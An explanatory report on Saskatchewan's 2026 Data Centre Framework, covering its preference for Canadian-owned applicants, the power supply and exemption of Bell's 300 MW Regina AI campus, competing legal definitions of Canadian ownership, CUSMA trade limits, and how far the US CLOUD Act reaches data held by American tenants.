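# Saskatchewan's Data Centre Framework and its preference for Canadian applicants

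## What Saskatchewan announced, and what led to it

The Data Centre Framework is a Saskatchewan government policy for deciding which companies may build data centres in the western Canadian province. A data centre is a building full of computers that store data or run software for others. Jeremy Harrison, the minister responsible for Crown Investments Corporation (CIC), announced the framework on 27 August 2026. He made the announcement at a site near Regina, the provincial capital, where the telecommunications company Bell Canada is building a data centre for artificial intelligence. According to the Saskatchewan Party Caucus' *Saskatchewan Prioritizes Canadian Ownership and Sovereignty in New Data Centre Framework* (2026), a notice from the governing party's members that reproduces the opening of the government's release, the framework is meant to "help guide future investment opportunities,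 support economic growth" and keep the province competitive for private investors.

Harrison took reporters through six principles, which Cairns recorded in *Government introduces framework policy for AI data centre development* (2026). Blakes' *Shaping Data Centre Development*, a bulletin from a Canadian law firm, follows the framework's own wording more closely. Between them they give this list:

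1. Canadian ownership: the government prefers companies that Canadians own and that have their headquarters in Canada.
2. Data and AI sovereignty: a project must strengthen Canada's control over its own data and computing capacity.
3. Saskatchewan jobs and partnerships: a project must bring significant investment and employment, and involve local partners.
4. Operating experience: the company must have a record as a reliable operator.
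5. Own power: the company must build or arrange its own electricity generation.
6. Central intake: CIC and the Ministry of Trade and Export Development jointly receive and judge all applications.

The principles are not all equally binding. Harrison described the fifth as a requirement that companies produce their power at their own cost and "behind the fence", meaning on their own site and for their own use. It is less clear whether the first is a requirement. CKOM, a radio station that carried that day's Canadian Press report, told readers that new data centres "must be Canadian-owned". Blakes pointed to the phrase "preferred partners" and asked whether the government meant a strict rule or a preference.

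Harrison's case for the policy rests mainly on jurisdiction. He argued that someone will build this infrastructure, probably in the United States if not in Canada, so the question is where it goes and "whose laws will govern it". Lexpert's *Saskatchewan’s data centre framework aims to support Canadian data and AI sovereignty* quotes that phrase from the government's release. The government also promised investors a quicker and more consistent procedure. It left the environmental assessment process unchanged, so developers must still work out for themselves whether their project needs an assessment.

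### AI data centres and the megawatt

An AI data centre holds chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers use them to train AI models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until it performs well on many examples. They use the same kind of chip to run the finished models for customers. Both jobs use a lot of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat, so a building with more chips needs a bigger power connection and a bigger cooling plant.

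This is why the industry measures a data centre's size by the power it can draw at any one moment, in megawatts (MW), more than by its floor area. Owners replace the chips every few years, but the power connection stays and limits how much computing the site can do. A typical data centre in the early 2000s used between 5 and 10 MW, according to The Flatlander's *How much power will the proposed Bell Regina data centre use?*. The first phase of Bell's campus will use 300 MW.

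For Saskatchewan, 300 MW is a very large load. *Opportunity Knocks*, a June 2026 policy paper by University of Regina professors Longo and Hurlbert, compares it to the consumption of about 300,000 of the province's households, or to BHP's Jansen potash mine, one of the largest industrial developments in Saskatchewan's history. The paper puts average demand on the provincial electricity company SaskPower's system at 2,600 to 3,500 MW, depending on the season, so a single 300 MW customer would add 9 to 12% to the average load. If that customer drew its full 300 MW all year, it would consume about 2.6 million megawatt-hours.

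SaskPower's power stations can produce about 5,900 MW in total, but the utility has much less to spare than the thousands of megawatts left after subtracting average demand. Demand rises above the average at peak times, wind turbines stand idle on some of the coldest evenings, and the utility has to hold plants in reserve in case others break down. A data centre that runs day and night adds to demand at every peak.

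### A government that owns the utilities

Before August 2026, Saskatchewan had no procedure specifically for data centres. Blakes explains that developers had to follow general rules on electricity, environmental assessment and other permits. The government could still decide whether a large project went ahead, because it owns the companies such a project depends on. SaskPower has the exclusive right to supply electricity in the province, SaskEnergy supplies natural gas, and SaskTel runs telephone and fibre-optic networks. All three are Crown corporations, the Canadian term for government-owned companies, and CIC is their holding company. As minister for CIC, Harrison answers for the whole group.

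Local governments also have a say. A data centre in the countryside needs zoning and a development permit from the rural municipality (RM), and in the RM of Sherwood, where Bell is building, that step caused a dispute of its own. But a data centre also needs electricity, which an RM can't provide. Ben Beveridge, a Saskatchewan consultant writing in Policy Options, reported that Bell's chief executive, Mirko Bibic, had confirmed that power was the main reason for choosing the province.

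Much of the work on the Bell project falls to the Crown corporations. The Government of Saskatchewan's *Saskatchewan Welcomes Historic Investment, New Jobs and Partnerships* (2026) describes their roles. SaskPower is building the transmission connection and expected to finish its first phase by the end of 2026. SaskTel will link the site to Bell's national fibre network. SaskEnergy would provide a new high-pressure gas pipeline and a metering station.

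SaskTel also has a commercial stake. It will offer AI products jointly with Bell to its own customers, and it already runs six data centres for cloud storage, the radio station CJME reported. So the province sells Bell electricity, owns a company that does business with Bell, and now judges applications from firms that may want to compete with Bell. The six principles don't address this overlap.

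Well before the framework, the government had made attracting data centres part of its energy security strategy and supply plan, which it released in the fall of 2025 and which looked to nuclear power in the long run. Harrison later said that sponsors of very large projects had been "lining up" since then because Saskatchewan could supply power that other provinces could not. The offer of grid power drew them, but the framework now withholds it from new data centres.

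### The first phase of the Bell campus

Bell and the province announced the project on 16 March 2026. The site covers 160 acres (65 hectares) of farmland, and the first phase has four buildings with a combined power demand of 300 MW. Bell Canada's *Bell AI Fabric Expands National Network with 300 MW Data Centre* (2026) says the project will be the largest purpose-built AI data centre development in Canada once complete. Bell supplies the buildings, power and cooling, and two tenants, both American companies, install their own computers.

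Bell expected to spend about $1.7 billion, including some $1.3 billion in 2026, and to fund it with debt and cash on hand. That is a heavy commitment even for a company of its size. BCE, Bell's parent, cut its 2026 free cash flow forecast from $3.3–$3.5 billion to $2.1–$2.3 billion.

The government and Bell both said the data centre would generate $12 billion in economic value for the province, counting jobs, tax revenue and wider benefits. But according to Beveridge, Bibic told the business channel BNN Bloomberg that the figure combines Bell's $1.7 billion with roughly $10 billion of computing hardware that the tenants will install. Longo and Hurlbert also treat the $12 billion as the total cost, including chips.

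These are different quantities. Hardware that an American tenant buys and owns is an investment located in Saskatchewan, but most of its price goes to chipmakers, and the tenant can take it away. The $12 billion is best read as the approximate cost of the buildings and the equipment inside them. The $720 million in provincial revenue that the government expects is a better guide to what public finances might gain, though it is also a forecast.

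Earthworks began in April 2026, the day after the RM's council approved a development agreement. By Harrison's announcement in August, crews were framing two of the four buildings. Bell expects the first stage to enter service in the first half of 2027, and The Logic reported that all four data halls should open that year.

Water drew as much public worry as electricity. Bell plans to cool the halls with a closed loop, in which the same fluid circulates through sealed pipes and releases its heat to the outside air. John Watson, a group president at Bell, said in August that the site would use no groundwater and that its water consumption would be zero. His claim is consistent with the design for routine cooling, since nothing evaporates. But Longo and Hurlbert note that the loop needs a first fill and occasional topping up from Regina's municipal supply, and Bell had not disclosed either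 volume when they wrote. They wanted the permit to require the closed loop, so that the commitment would not depend on a press statement.

### Where the 300 megawatts come from

The project's main power supply is SaskPower's grid. The government said so in March, and the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's registry entry, *Bell AI Fabric Data Centre Project* (2026), lists the same power source.

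The backup for the grid supply is less clear. In March the government described gas-fired generation on Bell's own site that would cover peak demand as well as serve as backup. Longo and Hurlbert put this plant at 300 MW, enough to carry the site's full load. In August, Watson said crews were installing diesel generators for backup, according to *Saskatchewan says new data centres must be Canadian owned* (2026) from BNN Bloomberg, a channel owned by Bell's parent company. Neither account makes clear whether the diesel units will supplement the gas plant or replace it. This matters to the grid because a gas plant running at peak hours would relieve SaskPower when it has the least power to spare, while emergency diesel generators would normally supply little power in ordinary operation.

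SaskPower found the capacity for such a customer largely by refurbishing units 4 and 5 at the coal-fired Boundary Dam power station. Longo and Hurlbert put the units' combined output at about 278 MW, a little less than Bell's first phase will draw. Harrison said in March that the project hinged on "dispatchable baseload power", meaning generation that can run around the clock and that operators can call on when they need it. Harrison also said there would have been no announcement without the coal.

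Premier Scott Moe told reporters at the time that the grid had enough power for the data centre, according to Global News. That is compatible with what Harrison said only if the coal units return to service.

Longo and Hurlbert go further and argue that the province, which had been winding down coal, was in effect recommitting to it for a single commercial project. The dates only partly support that reading. SaskPower had an estimate for its coal refurbishment programme in late 2025, months before the Bell announcement, and Beveridge describes support for the data centre as only part of the programme's purpose. It seems fairer to say that the province had several reasons to keep its coal plants and that Bell's project then took up roughly the output of two units, though the effect on emissions is much the same either way.

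The programme's estimated cost was $900 million in late 2025, but Beveridge found a figure of $2.6 billion in SaskPower's later application to raise its rates by 3.9% in 2026 and again in 2027. The whole increase in cost cannot be attributed to the data centre, because SaskPower did not mention Bell in the application and has other projects to pay for, including a new 370 MW gas plant near Lanigan.

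Harrison responded to concerns about cost by saying that a new customer as large as Bell could help hold down future power costs. This reasoning is sound, because much of what a utility spends on plants and lines is fixed, and selling more power spreads that expense over more units. But other customers benefit only if Bell pays at least the full cost of serving it, including the cost of running any plant that SaskPower would otherwise have retired. Beveridge pointed out that the public did not know Bell's rate or the capital cost of the Crown corporations' work. Without those numbers, nobody outside the deal can check Harrison's claim.

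Before the framework existed, Beveridge drew the broader lesson that Saskatchewan had bargained badly because it lacked standing rules. He proposed that the province price scarce power by competitive bidding, make companies' promises binding, define data sovereignty in law, require Indigenous ownership stakes, publish the terms of large deals and submit them to a committee of the legislature. The government's six principles also address sovereignty and local benefit. But instead of charging more for scarce power, as he wanted, the government decided to stop offering it to new data centres.

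### The refusal at Moose Jaw and the queue

A local company also asked SaskPower for up to 150 MW, half of what Bell received, for an AI data centre it proposed on the Valley View site in Moose Jaw, a city west of Regina. Tim McLeod, the province's justice minister and a member of the legislature for Moose Jaw, said the project would not go ahead. CJWW reported that he had been told the power request had failed and the application was not under serious consideration. The company still needed a development permit from the city, according to CKOM.

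On McLeod's account, electricity was the deciding factor. The company applying to build was local, so a preference for Canadian firms would not obviously have counted against it, and the city had not yet ruled on the permit. The province could choose among data centres before it had a policy on them by allocating power to one and withholding it from another, without published criteria.

Refurbishing old coal units could not have met the demand that followed. By late August the government had more than 30 applications for data centres, all of which it will now consider under the framework. Their sizes are not public. If each asked for just 100 MW, a third of Bell's first phase, the total would be more than 3,000 MW, about as much as SaskPower's customers now use on average. Requiring companies to bring their own power lets the government consider these proposals without finding the electricity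 itself. The government says the requirement is meant to avoid straining the grid and displacing power that Saskatchewan could export to other provinces.

### Why Bell's first phase is exempt

The first phase of the Bell campus is not subject to the framework. It draws on SaskPower's grid, which the fifth principle would rule out for a new project. Harrison called the project unique, saying that Bell had been a partner from the start and that the government wanted to move quickly and could do so "because power was available to allocate." The exemption does not cover further building. Bell Canada's *Bell AI Fabric to expand nation-building project in Saskatchewan* (2026) proposes expanding the project to 1.2 gigawatts (1,200 MW), and the additional power would come from new gas-fired generation.

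Reporters asked Harrison why the public had not seen the framework before construction began. He replied that the province had already been operating with the guidelines in mind. Brittney Senger, AI critic for the opposition New Democratic Party, asked where the transparency and accountability had been, in that case, while the Bell project was being developed.

Harrison's claim can hold for at most four of the six principles. Bell is a Canadian company with long experience running networks. It had an agreement with the George Gordon First Nation on procurement and workforce development, and it had promised to reserve a significant portion of the site's power for Canadian computing needs. But Bell did not bring its own main power supply, and the central intake that every later applicant must go through did not yet exist.

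## Who counts as a Canadian applicant

The framework, which Blakes quotes, describes the province's "preferred partners" as companies that are Canadian-owned and have their headquarters in Canada. A company has to meet both conditions, so a Canadian headquarters is not enough for the Canadian arm of a foreign group. Money.ca's *'Our government chooses Canada'* reports, from public registry records, that Amazon Web Services Canada Inc. lobbied provincial officials over cloud contracts and infrastructure support. Amazon owns that company, so it would not meet the ownership condition even if it moved its head office to Regina.

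### A bar or a preference

The word "preferred" normally leaves room for non-Canadian applicants, but several outlets reported Canadian ownership as a requirement. BNN Bloomberg used "must be Canadian owned" in its headline, although its story began with the government "prioritizing" Canadian ownership. *Saskatchewan unveils framework prioritizing Canadian-owned data-centre projects* (Singh, 2026) also used "prioritizing". Money.ca made the strongest claim, that provincial officials considered domestic ownership "non-negotiable", but it named no official who had said so.

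Harrison's recorded remarks don't settle whether Canadian ownership is required. Cairns reported that he put ownership at the top of the list for data security and told reporters it was important for Canadian companies "to be the proponent companies", the ones that apply to build. He said a project "must" contribute to data sovereignty and called self-supplied power a "requirement", but reporters didn't quote him using either word about ownership. CJME listed a Canadian proponent among the framework's top two requirements but also described the framework as a guideline for the officials who will judge applications.

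The framework's own wording should count for more than a reporter's paraphrase, so a strong preference seems the better reading. But officials could reject every foreign-owned applicant without contradicting anything the government has published.

If the province barred foreign-owned companies, it would reject an American-owned company without considering its power plant or hiring plans, and it would need an exact definition of a Canadian applicant to decide who was eligible. If it only preferred Canadian applicants, the same company might make up for its ownership with a better project, and officials would have to decide how many jobs or megawatts outweigh foreign ownership. The six principles give no weights for that comparison.

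Any company in the queue with foreign shareholders now has to guess whether to restructure, look for a Canadian partner or give up. *NDP blasts government’s AI data centre framework* (Cairns, 2026) reports that the opposition's Brittney Senger dismissed the document as a "six-point infographic". Her description is partisan, but the published text is about that brief on ownership.

### How much ownership, and whose

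Blakes also asks whether less than 100% Canadian ownership is enough, and whether the principle covers a data centre's landlord, its tenants or both.

Harrison's phrase "proponent companies" suggests that the principle applies to a data centre's landlord rather than its tenants. The Bell campus supports the same reading. Both of its tenants are American, so its first phase would fail the principle if tenants were covered, yet Harrison says the province backed Bell with these guidelines in mind.

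A test of whether the landlord is Canadian does not cover most of the investment in a data centre. Torys' *Canada promotes investment in sovereign, large‑scale AI data centres* (2026), a law-firm bulletin, cites an estimate by the investment company Brookfield that a very large data centre costs about $10 million per megawatt to build and more than $30 million per megawatt to fill with computing equipment. On those figures, a landlord that owns the building but not the equipment owns at most a quarter of the site's value.

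The same estimate shows why the percentage matters. A 300 MW building would cost about $3 billion before anyone installed a computer, and an applicant under the framework must pay for a power supply as well. Few Canadian companies can raise that much alone, so many applications will probably involve foreign money in some form. A workable definition has to deal with at least four of those forms:

- **Listed companies.** Anyone can buy shares in BCE, Bell's parent, on a stock exchange, and the foreign-held portion changes with every day's trading. A 100% rule would exclude it.
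- **Joint ventures.** A foreign partner with 40% of the shares can hold vetoes over the budget, the chief executive or the choice of tenants. It then has much of the power of an owner without a majority.
- **Lenders.** A foreign bank may own no shares at all but hold the building as security, and it can take the building over if the borrower defaults.
- **Later sales.** A company can be wholly Canadian on the day of approval and sell to a foreign buyer a year later. The principles contain no rule about this.

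### Tests that Canadian governments already use

Saskatchewan defines Canadian ownership for farmland purposes in Part VI of The Saskatchewan Farm Security Act. A company is Canadian-owned only if Canadian residents or other Canadian-owned entities hold all of its shares. Any company listed on a stock exchange is therefore non-Canadian, whoever its shareholders are. The same rule applies to partnerships and joint ventures. A non-Canadian entity may hold no more than 10 acres of farmland, owned or leased, unless the provincial Farm Land Security Board permits more.

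Under the Act, a company that stops being Canadian-owned has one year to sell its excess land, or longer if the board allows it. A foreign lender that takes over farmland from a defaulting borrower has two years before the land counts towards its limit. In an investigation, the landholder must prove that it complies.

The Act's ownership test would suit data centres poorly. It excludes pension plans, so a project owned entirely by a Canadian pension fund would fail. On a plain reading, Bell would fail too, because its shares belong to a listed parent. The Act could still affect data centres, since it defines farmland as rural land that is used for farming or could be, and the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada describes Bell's 65-hectare site as agricultural. A developer that wants a large rural site may therefore need the board's permission, however CIC reads the ownership principle. For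 a foreign company, that is a firmer legal obstacle than anything in the framework.

Under the Investment Canada Act, the federal law on foreign takeovers, a company is Canadian-controlled if one Canadian, or a group of Canadians who vote together, owns most of its voting shares. If there is no such owner or group, majority ownership by Canadians is still enough, provided no foreign investor controls the company in fact through its shares. Even a company with mostly foreign shareholders can qualify if nobody controls it and two-thirds of its directors are Canadian. A widely held company like BCE can therefore count as Canadian, although the farmland law would exclude it.

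The federal Act also applies to later sales. An investor that buys a majority of a company's voting shares acquires control, and one that buys between a third and a half is presumed to do so unless it can show otherwise. Foreign investors that acquire control have to notify Ottawa and, for large enough deals, obtain its approval. Ottawa can also review smaller stakes on national security grounds. But Saskatchewan could not rely on these federal decisions to enforce a condition of its own.

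Two recent federal programmes are closer to the framework's subject. In January 2026 the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), invited proposals for "sovereign" AI data centres of more than 100 MW. ISED's intake form, *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres*, required applicants to state whether a "Canadian-controlled organization" would hold majority control of the project, and to name their parent company, shareholders, lenders and intended tenants. The form does not define "Canadian-controlled", and applicants who answered no could explain why in up to 1,500 characters. Torys concluded that the form seemed to leave open what kinds of organisation could lead a project, even though the government was encouraging Canadian firms to apply.

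The stricter programme offers up to about $890 million in federal money for a public supercomputer. ISED's *Program guide* requires the core computing and storage equipment to be "owned or contractually controlled by Canadian entities", and Canadian institutions must decide who uses it and for what. Applicants must identify whoever ultimately controls the site, disclose any foreign stake in that controller, and explain who will own and control the equipment throughout the facility's life. Torys' *Canada launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026) sums this up as Canadian ownership or "legally enforceable control", and notes that it still leaves some room for foreign involvement. One passage of the guide calls for safeguards that "limit instances" in which a foreign party could restrict access on its own, while another calls for safeguards to ensure that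 it cannot.

### One invented applicant, four answers

Suppose a private company in Saskatoon applies to build a 200 MW data centre. Canadian investors hold 60% of its voting shares, and an American partner holds the other 40%, with vetoes over the budget and any new tenant. An American cloud company will rent the whole building and install its own chips. The supercomputer programme accepts only universities and non-profit organisations as lead applicants, so the table uses only the programme's sovereignty test.

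| Test | 60% Canadian shares | Partner's vetoes | American tenant | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan farmland law | Too few; all must be Canadian | No effect | No effect on the owner's status | Non-Canadian |
| Investment Canada Act | Enough if one Canadian or a voting group holds them | Matter if the 60% is scattered | No effect | Probably Canadian |
| Federal data centre call | Support a claim of majority control | For assessors to judge | Applicant must disclose it | Can compete |
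| Federal supercomputer programme | Cover the building only | Conflict with Canadian control over users | Owns the core equipment | Fails without contracts that shift control |

The company could fix only some of these problems. If the partner sold its shares to Canadians, the company would pass the farmland test even with its American tenant. But the sale would help little under the supercomputer programme, where the main obstacle is the tenant's ownership of the chips.

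CIC's support for Bell best fits the Investment Canada Act's approach, because Bell is a Canadian-controlled landlord and the nationality of its tenants did not stop the project. If the province is mainly concerned with who can use the computers and who can switch them off, the supercomputer test suits it better. But Bell's first phase would pass that test only if its contracts gave Canadians control over machines that American companies own.

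### The case for preferring Canadian companies

Harrison's main argument is still that the likely alternative to building in Canada is the United States. He also told reporters that the security of data and AI would become as important to nation states as energy security, CKOM reported. In the government's release, which Lexpert quotes, he also cited Canadian jobs and billions of dollars in investment.

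This is a good argument for building in Canada, but a weaker one for preferring Canadian owners. An American-owned data centre near Regina would also be in Canada, employ people there and have to obey Canadian law. To justify preferring Canadian owners, the government also has to argue that a foreign owner may have to obey its home government as well, and could hand over data or cut off service on that government's orders. That is a reasonable worry, although Canadian ownership removes only part of the risk.

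The federal government plans to test for the risk directly when it buys sovereign cloud services. CanadaBuys' *Request for Information* says bidders would have to show that no foreign order could compel access to data or interrupt service, either through them or through their ultimate parent. A Canadian company with a large American business might struggle to show that, even though it would pass any test based on shareholders.

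A foreign company that Saskatchewan turns away could also go to Alberta, where Meta announced plans in July 2026 for a $13 billion AI data centre north of Edmonton. The infrastructure would still be in Canada, but Saskatchewan would lose the jobs. The province can be selective only if enough of the waiting applications come from Canadian companies with the money to build, and the government has not said how many do.

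Money.ca placed the policy in the context of "escalating trade friction with Washington" in the summer of 2026. Harrison seemed to allude to similar tensions when he said the reasons for preferring Canadian companies had become more apparent over "the last number of weeks", though he named no event in the remarks CKOM quoted. The dispute probably made the preference easier to defend in public. It is unlikely to have prompted the preference, because Harrison said the government had held this view from the beginning, and federal officials were already asking about Canadian control in January.

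### What the trade agreement requires

Trade agreements restrict preferences for domestic owners. The main agreement here is the Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA), which took effect in July 2020. Under Article 14.4, Canada must treat American and Mexican investors no less favourably than its own investors "in like circumstances", both when they set up a business and when they run one. The investment chapter also applies to provincial measures. A province must treat investors from the other two countries at least as well as it treats any Canadian investor in a similar position.

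If Saskatchewan ranked an American applicant below a Canadian one because of its ownership, the United States would have a plausible complaint. Calling the principle a preference would not solve the problem, because the obligation covers less favourable treatment as well as exclusion. Article 14.10 raises a related difficulty because it generally forbids governments from making investors favour local goods or services, and Blakes notes that the framework gives priority to local products.

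Canada would have several defences. Whether two investors are in like circumstances depends partly on whether a government distinguishes between them for legitimate public welfare objectives, and Canada could argue that protecting data is one. Article 32.2 also lets a country take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. Saskatchewan would need Ottawa to raise that defence, because Canada is the party to the agreement. The agreement's protection for older discriminatory measures would not help, because it covers only measures that already existed in 2020.

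Article 19.12 prohibits a government from requiring companies to use or locate computing facilities in its territory as a condition of doing business there. This rule poses little threat to Saskatchewan's preference for Canadian applicants. The province is choosing among companies that already want to build there, and it does not require companies that serve its residents to keep their computers in the province. The rule would matter if Saskatchewan later barred firms from doing business in the province unless they used Canadian data centres.

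None of this has been tested against the framework, and Blakes does not list trade law among its open questions. A rejected American company could not bring its own arbitration claim under CUSMA, because the agreement's investor arbitration does not cover new disputes between American investors and Canada. The US government would have to bring a case against Canada or raise the policy in wider trade talks. The second seems more likely in a year of trade friction.

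CUSMA's future is also under negotiation. Its first joint review was due on 1 July 2026, eight weeks before Harrison's announcement. If the three governments do not all agree to extend the agreement, they have to review it every year, but it stays in force until 2036. Not extending it would therefore not, by itself, release Saskatchewan from the rule on equal treatment. A country can leave earlier on six months' written notice.

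## How far Canadian ownership protects data

The framework's second principle is that data centres should strengthen Canada's control over its data and computing capacity. CJME reported that Harrison called data sovereignty and security the overarching objective of the guidelines. In the government's release, quoted by Lexpert, he said building in Canada would "ensure Canadian data is protected by Canadian laws and regulations."

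An American-owned data centre near Regina would also have to obey Canadian law, so preferring Canadian owners protects data only if it keeps other countries' laws from applying. Whether those laws apply depends mostly on who runs the computers, but the ownership principle appears to cover only the company that owns the building and rents it out.

### Residency and sovereignty

Data residency means storing data inside a given country. Data sovereignty means that one country's law controls the data and no other country can compel anyone to hand it over. A company can achieve residency by choosing where to store its data, but sovereignty also depends on where the company is incorporated, who its parent is and where it does business.

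The Government of Canada's *Data sovereignty* (2025), an index of federal guidance, lists storage requirements separately from the risk that foreign governments will gain access to Canadian data in the cloud. Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, told the CBC that digital sovereignty partly means that Canadian data isn't subject to foreign law, according to CFJC Today.

Harrison conflated the two ideas in August when he argued that Canada can have data sovereignty only if the infrastructure is in Canada. Location matters because US police with a warrant can seize a server in Texas, whoever owns it, but not one in Regina. But moving a server doesn't change its owner's legal duties. American cloud companies already sell data residency to Canadians. BetaKit's *Canada hopes to build a sovereign cloud to counter US dominance* mentions a Google product that keeps information within the country.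 Experts it cites warn that US law can still reach such data, under the CLOUD Act or the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs spying rather than criminal cases.

AI sovereignty covers more than control of data. Blakes' *AI Sovereignty* (2026) defines it as Canada's ability to control how AI systems are developed, deployed, governed and secured within its jurisdiction. Canada could have full legal control of its data and still lack it if a foreign supplier could withdraw the chips or models.

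### What the CLOUD Act allows

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. A US appeals court ruled in 2016 that an American warrant could not be used to obtain them. The Supreme Court was about to decide the case when Congress passed the Act in 2018, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains. Since then, a provider's duty to disclose data has not depended on where the data is stored.

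The Act applies to companies under US jurisdiction that offer the public electronic communications, such as email, or computer storage and processing, as cloud companies do. Any company incorporated in the United States is under US jurisdiction. A foreign company with offices or customers there may be too, depending on how strong those ties are and how they relate to the case. The U.S. Department of Justice has stressed that the Act did not change which companies are under US jurisdiction. Global Data Review (2019) discussed how the Act could apply to providers based abroad.

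US investigators normally need a warrant to obtain the contents of someone's communications, and a judge issues one only on probable cause to believe that the material contains evidence of a crime. US law then requires the provider to disclose any of that material in its "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States (Civic Source, *18 U.S.C. § 2713*).

Congress did not define "possession, custody, or control". *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), co-written by the law professor Peter Swire, tries to define the phrase. In other kinds of case, some US courts have held that a company controls whatever it has a legal right to obtain. Others have also counted whatever it could obtain in practice. If an American parent company can log in to its Canadian subsidiary's servers, the broader reading probably covers the data on them, even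 if the subsidiary is legally a separate company.

A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the warrant on the grounds that it doesn't control the data, that the warrant is too broad, or that obeying it would break another country's law. The CLOUD Act created a special procedure for that last objection, but only for the laws of countries that have signed an agreement with the United States under the Act, and Canada has not. A provider that faces both a US warrant and a Canadian privacy law has to rely on older case law, under which a US court weighs the interests of both countries, according to Inside Privacy's *Department of Justice Releases White Paper on CLOUD Act*. A court can also forbid the provider to tell its customer about the warrant.

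Australia and the United Kingdom have agreements with the United States under the CLOUD Act. Canada began negotiating one in 2022, and Mondaq's *The Privacy Advantage of Canadian Data Centres* (undated) describes the talks as ongoing. It argues that because Canada has no agreement, a data centre "exclusively under Canadian control" is outside the Act's scope. US investigators who want its data have to use the mutual legal assistance treaty, under which they ask the Canadian government for help and a Canadian judge decides whether to order disclosure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) acknowledges that foreign governments have long found this kind of process too cumbersome.

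An agreement would therefore have mixed effects on Canadian sovereignty. American providers could use the special procedure to defend Canadian privacy law. But US investigators could send some orders in serious criminal cases to Canadian companies without going through a Canadian judge.

Other countries have powers similar to the American one. The Justice Department points out that the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, requires its members, which include Canada, to be able to compel providers in their territory to disclose data they control, wherever it is stored. The US power matters more because American companies run much of the world's cloud computing.

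### Where an order could reach the data

A data centre contains several layers of business. The table shows who holds each layer in the first phase of the Bell campus and what a US order could obtain from it. The last column assumes that the ownership principle covers only landlords.

| Layer | Who holds it at Bell's first phase | Could a US order obtain readable data? | Does the ownership principle cover it? |
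|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Bell | Unlikely | Yes |
| Chips and servers | CoreWeave and Cerebras | Only if their owner also runs them or can log in | No |
| Cloud operator | CoreWeave and Cerebras | Yes | No |
| Customer | Varies | Yes, if the customer is under US jurisdiction | No |
| Encryption keys | Operator or customer, depending on the contract | Yes, if a company under US jurisdiction holds both keys and data | No |

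Bell also sells space to clients who bring their own hardware, in what Bell's *Sovereign data centres* calls "private caged environments". A landlord normally has no password for its tenants' machines. A court could perhaps order an American landlord to remove a disk from a tenant's server, since the disk is on its premises, but if the tenant had encrypted the disk, the landlord would have nothing readable to hand over. The ownership principle therefore covers the landlord, the party from which a US order is least likely to obtain data.

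The company that designs a chip is often not the company that runs it. Nvidia, for example, can't normally read what a customer computes on a processor it has sold. According to CFJC Today, Jennifer Pybus of York University warned that US access could be a problem at Bell's facilities and noted that Bell uses chips from the American company Groq. Her concern is justified to the extent that Groq operates those chips as a cloud service. If a Canadian company bought the same chips and ran them itself, Groq's nationality would matter for future supplies but would not give a US prosecutor access to the data.

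The cloud operator is the most exposed layer. Its staff create the accounts, maintain the storage and make the backups, so it can usually find and copy a customer's files without entering the building.

Encryption can protect the files even then, provided that only the customer holds the keys. The operator must still comply with a warrant, but it can only hand over scrambled data. This works well for archives but less well for AI, because the records have to be readable inside the chip while a model processes them. Some recent processors reduce the risk by encrypting their working memory so that the operator can't read it, but the customer then has to trust the chip's designer.

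### CoreWeave and Cerebras

Bell divided the first phase between two companies, according to Hemmadi (2026) in *Bell goes even bigger on AI with a huge Saskatchewan data centre*. Cerebras, a California company that designs very large chips and sells computing on them, takes 160 MW. CoreWeave, a New Jersey company that rents out Nvidia processors, takes the other 140 MW. Both companies are under US jurisdiction.

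CoreWeave and Cerebras are American, and so are their main customers. CoreWeave serves Microsoft and OpenAI, and Cerebras has agreed to supply OpenAI with 750 MW of computing across its sites. Much of the work done near Regina may therefore involve no Canadian data, and that work would raise no question of Canadian data sovereignty.

The question of how far Canadian ownership protects data does arise for the capacity that Bell has promised to Canadians. Bell's chief executive, Mirko Bibic, told BNN Bloomberg in March that the data centre was "fully allocated" to the two tenants, but that Bell had reserved "a significant amount of compute capacity" for its own clients' sovereign AI needs. The tenants' shares of 160 and 140 megawatts add up to the centre's full 300, so the reserved capacity can't be a separate block of power left over for Canadian machines.

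The most likely explanation is that Bell will resell its tenants' computing power. A Bell spokesperson told Hemmadi that the company could sell some of Cerebras's processing power to government and business clients. Bell's announcement, reprinted in Pipeline's *Bell AI Fabric Expands National Network*, also promised Bell's customers access to Cerebras technology. If Bell does resell this power, at least part of the "sovereign" capacity will run on hardware that an American company owns and probably operates.

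Neither Bell nor the Government of Saskatchewan has said how large that capacity is. Bell promised a significant portion of the facility's power, while the government said a significant portion of its computing. Beveridge, writing in Policy Options, found no public document that defined the share or explained what "sovereign" legally required of Bell or its tenants. He concluded that without such definitions the word is "just a marketing label." His judgment is harsh but fair given the published record, although the private contracts may contain more.

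A member of the George Gordon First Nation made a stronger charge in a *Formal Request for Designation* (2026), which asked the federal environment minister to order an impact assessment of the project. The member argued that the claim of Canadian AI sovereignty was false because the CLOUD Act would give US authorities jurisdiction over data stored at the facility. This is right about data that the two tenants control but too broad for the whole building. The Act's reach depends on the provider, so it would not cover a Canadian-run service merely because CoreWeave's servers were in the next hall.

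According to the request, CoreWeave created a division for US government and defence customers in October 2025. That may give the company a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Washington, but it would have the same duty to obey a warrant without the division.

### A hospital's records in the same building

Suppose a hospital in Regina rents processors from CoreWeave at the Bell campus to run an AI model that summarises patient charts. The charts travel by fibre to the site, where CoreWeave's storage holds them and its chips process them. The data stays in Saskatchewan, so the hospital has satisfied any residency rule.

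A US prosecutor investigating a prescription fraud then obtains a warrant for files in the hospital's account and serves it on CoreWeave in New Jersey. CoreWeave's staff find the files over the network and send copies without visiting the building, and Bell may never hear about it. Saskatchewan's health privacy law still binds the hospital, but it doesn't cancel the warrant. CoreWeave could contest the warrant at its own expense.

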